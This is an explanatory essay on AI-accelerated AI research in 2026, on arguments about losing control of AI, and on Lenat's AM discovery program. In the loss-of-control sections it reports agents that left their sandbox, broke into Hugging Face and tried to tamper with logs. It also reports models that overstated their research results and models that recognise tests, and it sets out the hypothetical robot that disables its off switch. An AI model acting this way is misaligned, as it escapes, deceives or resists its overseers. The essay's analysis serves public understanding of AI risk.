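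Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up researchers' work would not show how much faster AI itself is improving. Suppose a researcher needs two days to write an experiment that then runs for eight. If AI makes the writing 12 times faster, the whole process takes a little over eight days instead of ten, a speedup of about 22 percent. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues more generally that speeding up employees does not speed up progress by the same amount.

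Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in the year, METR tried to measure the results of the research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is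 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
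| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public cannot see | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The 95 percent interval accounts only for errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how many of the test tasks are hard, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team, but not all, shared the overall judgement.

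Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single large jump at Claude Mythos, which arrived in April 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that models Anthropic never released rule this out. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

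METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to write, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI had not yet made major contributions on its own to the most important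 parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check the most important evidence and must take METR's word for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued, perhaps rightly, that these details could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and that one member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic.

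Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. From the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

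### AI assistance or a new way of training?

AI progress had sped up once before. In 2024 companies began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster from April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

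The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts that dates from 2024, that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, roughly a doubling, but not until late 2025. Two companies each sped up once, so the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as they were before 2024. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic simply got large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI did.

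This is a good objection to using the index as evidence of AI's influence. It might also explain why METR's figure is lower for all developers, since OpenAI's acceleration came early in METR's baseline period. The objection is partly consistent with METR's conclusions, because METR also thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If a one-time change in training caused the acceleration, progress should continue at the new, faster pace, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

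### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

Reasoning training cannot explain a second set of figures, from OpenAI, because they concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Researchers often express loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely next words.

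On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki hoped that developers could use perplexity to set shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fitted two straight lines to the results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

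The pseudonymous gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ideas from its human researchers and then used computing power it already had, loss would fall quickly for several months with little help from AI. As gw says, this should be the default explanation, at least while the steep line covers less than a year.

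Loss is also only a partial measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that loss and capability diverge because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output.

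So OpenAI's record shows that something changed in pretraining, but not that AI caused the change. A more direct test is to give AI systems a research problem and observe what they do.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Whether a shortage of chips would hold back an intelligence explosion depends partly on how well AI chooses its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran all the experiments, so the model being tested only had to design them and draw conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts they recruited, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

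Another year at that rate would make AI about 37 times as efficient as the best human attempts. That projection rests on only eight tasks, and researchers in a company also have to decide which questions deserve an experiment. Still, a growing advantage of this kind could reduce how much fixed computing power limits research.

AI did much worse when it had to come up with the idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published the same month, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a serious fault when the next round of research builds on those reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the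 task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are hard to interpret. Such tests may become harder to run as models learn from more recent research.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had asked a broader question in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. Narayanan, who worked on the study, says it showed limits in the agents' creativity and judgement, but he thinks AI could overcome them in the near future.

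METR saw a similar pattern when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week. But the model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

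By mid-2026, AI could do the engineering in a research project but could not reliably tell a good result from a bad one. *TasteVal* suggests that one part of this judgement has improved quickly since then. Nobody has yet repeated the harder tests on the newest models using problems whose answers were not available to them.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, that puts today's between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 0.56.

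Naam argues that AI can handle only short pieces of real research, and that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before. Companies also need exponentially more chips and money to keep up the present pace, and much of AI's help may therefore go into preventing a slowdown. As of September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

Two months later, Naam (2026) added evidence from inside the companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters sometimes convert a model's benchmark scores into a METR time horizon. For the best models of September 2026, this method gives 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work and 177 times what Google found, which would make the real horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

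Benchmarks exaggerate partly because a program has to grade the answers, which limits the tasks to ones with clear answers, and real work often has none. The exact ratios are uncertain, though, because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam considers. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent. A gap of more than a hundredfold probably reflects a real difference, but not necessarily one that large.

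METR's report, published between Naam's two essays, contradicts his view that progress was not speeding up, at least at Anthropic. Naam replied that Anthropic was irresponsible to withhold the most compelling evidence. If METR is right, AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is 80 percent of the way from 1 to 1.9. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that multiplies growth by 1.7 once it has taken full effect has a strength of about 0.41. Naam's range allows a factor of at most 1.25.

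METR's estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with Naam's number, but it is compatible with his conclusion, because 0.41 is still well below 1. But the loop may not have taken full effect yet, in which case it is stronger than this calculation suggests.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a position close to Naam's using a different argument. According to the summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

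Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI will progress at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI surpasses the best people within a few years in any field where it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and that AI research is such a field. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he concedes that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

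Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Nobody knows for certain whether a training method works at full scale until a company has paid for a full-scale run. Patel's argument fits small experiments much better, and these make up a large part of AI research. It would seriously weaken the argument if models kept failing tests like Epoch AI's despite all that practice.

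### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, asked in November 2026 what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question applies to all these measurements. At Anthropic, Claude writes code and runs experiments, largely for people who decide what to pursue, and the product is a different model. This counts as self-improvement only if the "self" is the whole company rather than one model, and by that standard Intel has been improving itself for decades.

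The usual definition of recursive self-improvement counts AI systems that build their successors as well as those that modify themselves. It still matters how much of the design work AI does, and METR could only guess at that share. Narayanan notes that the highest of Anthropic's levels of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, still stood at 0 percent. He expects people to hand over any work they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the work between those tasks, which is harder to describe. If he is right, the pace of self-improvement will continue to depend on people even when AI does every task they can specify.

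### Has the singularity begun?

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In 2026, Altman, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others said the singularity had begun. Whether these statements are true depends on how their terms are defined.

If such claims refer to Kurzweil's accelerating change, they are true but not new, since he thinks change has been accelerating throughout the history of life. He does not expect the merger he calls the Singularity until 2045.

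Vinge's test for the singularity was the arrival of minds greater than human. AI has solved a famous problem before mathematicians could, but it failed to match human researchers at inventing a training method. The future has also not become impossible to predict. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. If METR is right, he was wrong by a wide margin, but one bad forecast doesn't show that prediction has become impossible.

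Good's intelligence explosion needs a self-sustaining loop, and every estimate of the loop's current strength, from Naam's 0.1 to Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56, is too low for that. Altman's essay makes a weaker claim on this point than its opening suggests. He described AI's help to AI researchers as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without people.

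The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter Noahpinion as if the intelligence explosion has started and superintelligence is already here, yet he observes that little has changed apart from a boom in data centres. Good and Vinge had in mind an event that would change the world much more. Smith thinks the debate over an explosion may be the wrong one to have, and he expects AI to become superhuman at most things with or without one.

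The statements are easiest to defend as a prediction that today's feedback will grow into an explosion. That could be true, because a feedback loop close to the threshold for an explosion looks much like ordinary acceleration. But people will only be able to tell when the explosion began afterwards.

### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.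 Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their scenario did not reach that level until five months later. On other measures, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July.

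In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The three forecasters had relied on METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, and their dates moved only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

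Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached similar dates from different figures. He extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out.

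The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24, which is within the range that Greenblatt expected before the report. If the true speed-up is 3, the same share gives a factor of 2.6, and the new forecasts may be too cautious. METR said that it would not be surprised by a true speed-up of either 1.3 or 3.

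## Why might people lose control?

In 1965 Good attached one condition to his ultraintelligent machine, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people already more or less control a docile machine, and one that isn't docile would give worthless advice about control. Good (1959) had written more bluntly in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that machines designing better machines might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

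Turing mentioned a cruder safeguard in a 1951 warning quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He said people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected that people would still feel humbled.

People might lose control of an AI even if it has a good aim and an off switch, for four reasons. People often treat these reasons as one, but only some of them depend on superintelligence.

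### Speed, obscurity, goals and competition

Events might move too fast for people to make decisions. This can happen even with very simple machines. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was wrong. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, it could bring a century's worth of progress in a decade, even without a software feedback loop. At that pace, a law that took five years to pass would come into force after fifty years' worth of new technology. Only the most extreme speed-up, in which years of progress take weeks, needs an intelligence explosion.

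People might also be unable to follow the machine's reasoning, which is already true to some extent. Nobody can tell why a language model made a decision by reading its billions of weights, and large teams of agents produce more text than people can check. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* that monitoring the work of AI agents now requires AI, as the South Korean news site iNews24 reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026).

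People might not understand a superintelligence's reasons even after a patient explanation. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that such a machine would be difficult to instruct sensibly, even if it was willing to obey. Suppose a finance minister asked for the best tax policy and got a plan that no economist could understand. The minister would have no good basis for approving it or asking for changes. People can sometimes check the result instead of the reasoning, as when a computer verifies a proof that no mathematician has followed, but nobody has a program that can verify a tax policy.

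The machine's goals might differ from ours, since even simple programs can end up with the wrong goal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor describe a boat-racing program that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Its programmers could switch it off, but if a superintelligent machine had the wrong goal, the mistake could be impossible to correct.

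A machine's goals might also change as it rewrites itself. If each new version has a 99 percent chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that the goal survives fifty rewrites is about 60 percent. It is also unclear what "keeping the goal" means if the machine's model of the world changes too.

Finally, competition might leave nobody able to stop developing AI. This could happen without superintelligence, since companies and armies have raced each other for centuries. Two companies might both prefer to slow down but keep going because each expects the other to keep going. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for slower development and regulatory review, while President Trump opposed regulation, according to *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI Really Destroy Humanity?") on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A company can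 pause alone for a while. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that summer or autumn. But the longer a company waits, the more it stands to lose if its rivals continue.

Good's docile machine would solve only the problem of goals. An obedient machine could still act too quickly for its owners to intervene, or give them a plan they couldn't evaluate. A government could also use such a machine to defeat everyone else.

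### Why almost any goal could cause trouble

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, all to play better chess. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument has roughly five premises.

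1. The machine has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee a good goal. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Some things help with almost any goal, including staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable, and having more resources.
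4. The machine is capable enough to recognise this and to get those things.
5. Neither the machine's goal nor anyone outside makes getting them too costly.

If all five are true, the machine will seek resources, resist shutdown and protect its goal, even though nobody programmed it to. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If disabling the switch creates only a 1 percent chance of missing the delivery, doing so raises the robot's chance of success from 90 to 99 percent. This gives the robot a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't fear death. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from giving it a new goal, such as sorting letters, because then the parcel would not arrive.

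*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a mathematical version of the third premise. For example, a machine might face two doors, one leading to shutdown and the other to a hall with three more rooms. If its goal ranks these four outcomes at random, its favourite will be one of the three rooms three times out of four, so most goals favour staying on. But the theorem assumes that machines pursue their goals perfectly, and it treats those goals as if they were picked at random. Neither is true of the models developers train, so the result doesn't show how likely a trained model is to seek power.

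Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved by competing with one another, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. His objection applies to a good deal of science fiction, but not to the parcel robot, which has no desire to dominate anyone. It disables its switch because being switched off would stop it from delivering the parcel.

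Philosophers have also questioned the second premise. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers noted that a highly rational machine might be moral on a view like Kant's, which ties morality to reason, but not necessarily on a view like Hume's, in which reason serves whatever goals a mind already has. But the argument requires only that an intelligent machine could have a bad goal, and some very intelligent people have had terrible goals.

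The first premise is easier to doubt. A language model asked to summarise a report is finished once it has written the summary, and owning a data centre would not help it do that. But companies increasingly sell agents that pursue a goal for hours or days. According to Wallstreetcn, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio believes recent incidents show that AI can already plan over days or weeks.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the machine's design. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine unsure of what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. If it thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting a person with good judgement decide is worth 6, because the person will block the action when it would do harm. The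 advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain about what people want, or if it expects the person to be wrong at least 40 percent of the time, as a machine far more capable than its owners might well do.

### What models did in 2026

Some models have already taken steps like those Omohundro described, on a small scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

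Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

Access and information are useful for many tasks, so the Hugging Face case fits the third premise. It doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own or cared about survival, and they were not superintelligent. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues, such as disclosure. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about a different incident for many months without making it public.

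Wallstreetcn reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed the summer's incidents on weak containment rather than an inner drive toward autonomy. Better containment might have stopped the agents, but its absence doesn't explain why they went beyond their task.

Developers would normally look for such behaviour in tests before release, but models can sometimes identify a situation as a likely test. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 30 percent of its tests and its successor in only 3 percent. The successor may be safer, but the score alone can't rule out that it recognises tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary work. Bengio worries that companies may be rewarding and selecting AI systems that cheat without getting caught.

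### Lanier and Dennett on giving control away

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the idea that technology has a course of its own. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argued that people create technology, and that a society that plays down human agency ends up denying people dignity and self-determination. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he proposed thinking of AI as a tool, and of a language model as a kind of collaboration among everyone whose writing went into it. On this view, a company that lets a program make decisions nobody checks has given control away, and talk of a machine seizing control only hides who was responsible.

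Lanier is right about responsibility, but people can be responsible for a machine they are unable to stop, just as engineers can be entirely to blame for a burst dam and still be unable to hold back the water. Competition is also a problem for his view, because everyone involved can exercise their agency and still get a result that none of them would have chosen.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that the real danger was people overestimating how much their tools understood and giving them authority far beyond their competence, rather than superior machines taking over. A tool that looks dependable makes this worse. If a program reads medical scans correctly 99 times out of 100, a busy doctor has little reason to keep checking, and after ten years the hospital may have no one left who can catch the program's mistakes.

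Dennett's danger, that people could already trust clueless machines too much, requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile goal. It also applies to AI research, where models have overstated their results. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of this research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. But Dennett's argument doesn't imply that more competent machines would be safe, because people could later trust a capable machine that has the wrong goal.

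### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this must lead to a loss of control, because a capable system has only as much power as people give it. Bostrom and others assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power.

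They expect to have time for this because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Electric generators brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

During that time, they argue, organisations can use ordinary controls, such as auditing systems before use, monitoring them during use, giving each program access only to what it needs, and installing automatic cut-offs. They think human approval of every action is unnecessary, and that people would soon approve actions without checking them. They also expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival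 Waymo.

They apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment about a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Such a machine would have to do well at smaller jobs long before anyone gave it real power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

This answer works well for machines that take orders too literally, but less well for systems that behave differently when tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They may be right, but the problem is harder to solve when models can recognise tests.

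The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that adoption is already fast. It cited the programming tool Cursor, whose makers claimed a million daily users and almost a billion lines of code a day. It also suggested that the US government might have used a chatbot to calculate its 2025 tariffs, which the government denies. The tariff claim is weak evidence, and programmers may adopt AI faster than most people.

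But programming is what matters for self-improvement. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent to over 80 percent in the sixteen months to May 2026. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection there. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition might be hardest to restrain there.

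Narayanan has since acknowledged that "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, could cause people to lose control. He thinks they can otherwise keep it as long as they oversee enough points in the research process. He considers regulating that loop a better approach than limiting computing power.

### The warning of September 2026

Public warnings became much more urgent in September 2026. Bengio told AFP (2026), "We're losing control". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

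Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, published their paper on 28 September. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automated AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They fear that defences would fall behind, particularly in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

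They also fear that AI systems could escape oversight and sabotage the development of their successors, and that some people could use AI to escape the control of others. A country with a modest military lead might use AI to make that lead decisive, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

The researchers did not ask for an immediate halt. They urged governments to consider these measures, among others:

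- requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and letting outside auditors check
- setting conditions for further development, possibly including limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period
- preparing ways to pause particular work in data centres and to verify international agreements
- making emergency plans for job losses, conflict and loss of control

They acknowledge that an intelligence explosion might not happen, and that experiments and supply chains might slow even superhuman systems. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except its favourite.

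Some critics distrust the people who give such warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the people warning most loudly are building the systems they warn about, and that their predictions distract from corporate accountability. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Commercial motives are a reason to check a company's claims, but most of the 22 authors do not work for AI companies, and they asked for more outside scrutiny of those companies.

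Pinker remained unconvinced that AI is so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander criticised Pinker's public writing. Pinker then published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), by the philosopher Dan Williams, distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. Someone could agree that AI will do more and more of the research and still doubt that this will produce superintelligence within a few years.

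The most detailed case against restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), came before the warning. They argue that limits on what companies can release would gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones, and that governments would then need ever stricter controls. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help wherever an attack came from.

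The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and auditing, which cover much of what the 22 researchers asked for first. Better defences for a power grid would not help anyone see what a model was doing inside the company where it was building its successor.

OpenAI has said of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", which Narayanan welcomed. To enforce such a rule, someone outside the company would have to detect when people had stopped playing a meaningful part in the research. Chan and colleagues concede that even the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely.

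## Why did work on a self-improving program lead to hand-built ontologies?

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started planning a program that would improve its own methods of discovery. In 1984 he turned to writing down common sense by hand, and he was still working on that project when he died in 2023. He was still interested in machines that learn, but he had concluded that a self-improving program stalls if it knows too little, so people would have to give it a large stock of knowledge first.

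Lenat's work is the clearest documented case of someone building a self-improving program, seeing it stop producing new ideas, and blaming a lack of groundwork. He also predicted when the groundwork would produce results, which makes his claim easier to check than most.

### A program that looked for interesting mathematics

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), was his doctoral project. It began with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and 243 heuristics. A heuristic is an informal rule of judgement that steers a program toward plausible ideas. Lenat called such rules "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). One of AM's heuristics was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly looser version may be more interesting.

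Another useful heuristic is to look for the inputs that make a function give extreme results. For example, the function that lists a number's divisors gives several for many numbers, but only two for some, 1 and the number itself. A program that collects the numbers with only two divisors has found the primes, though nobody told it that primes matter. AM found the primes and also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

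AM made new concepts by editing the short pieces of code that defined old ones. For example, its definition of "set of sets" was a few lines of Lisp code that tested whether something was a set and whether all its members were sets too. By replacing "set" with "list", AM got a definition of a sensible new concept, "list of lists". It then looked for examples and patterns. Lenat watched, and when he recognised a concept, he gave it its usual name.

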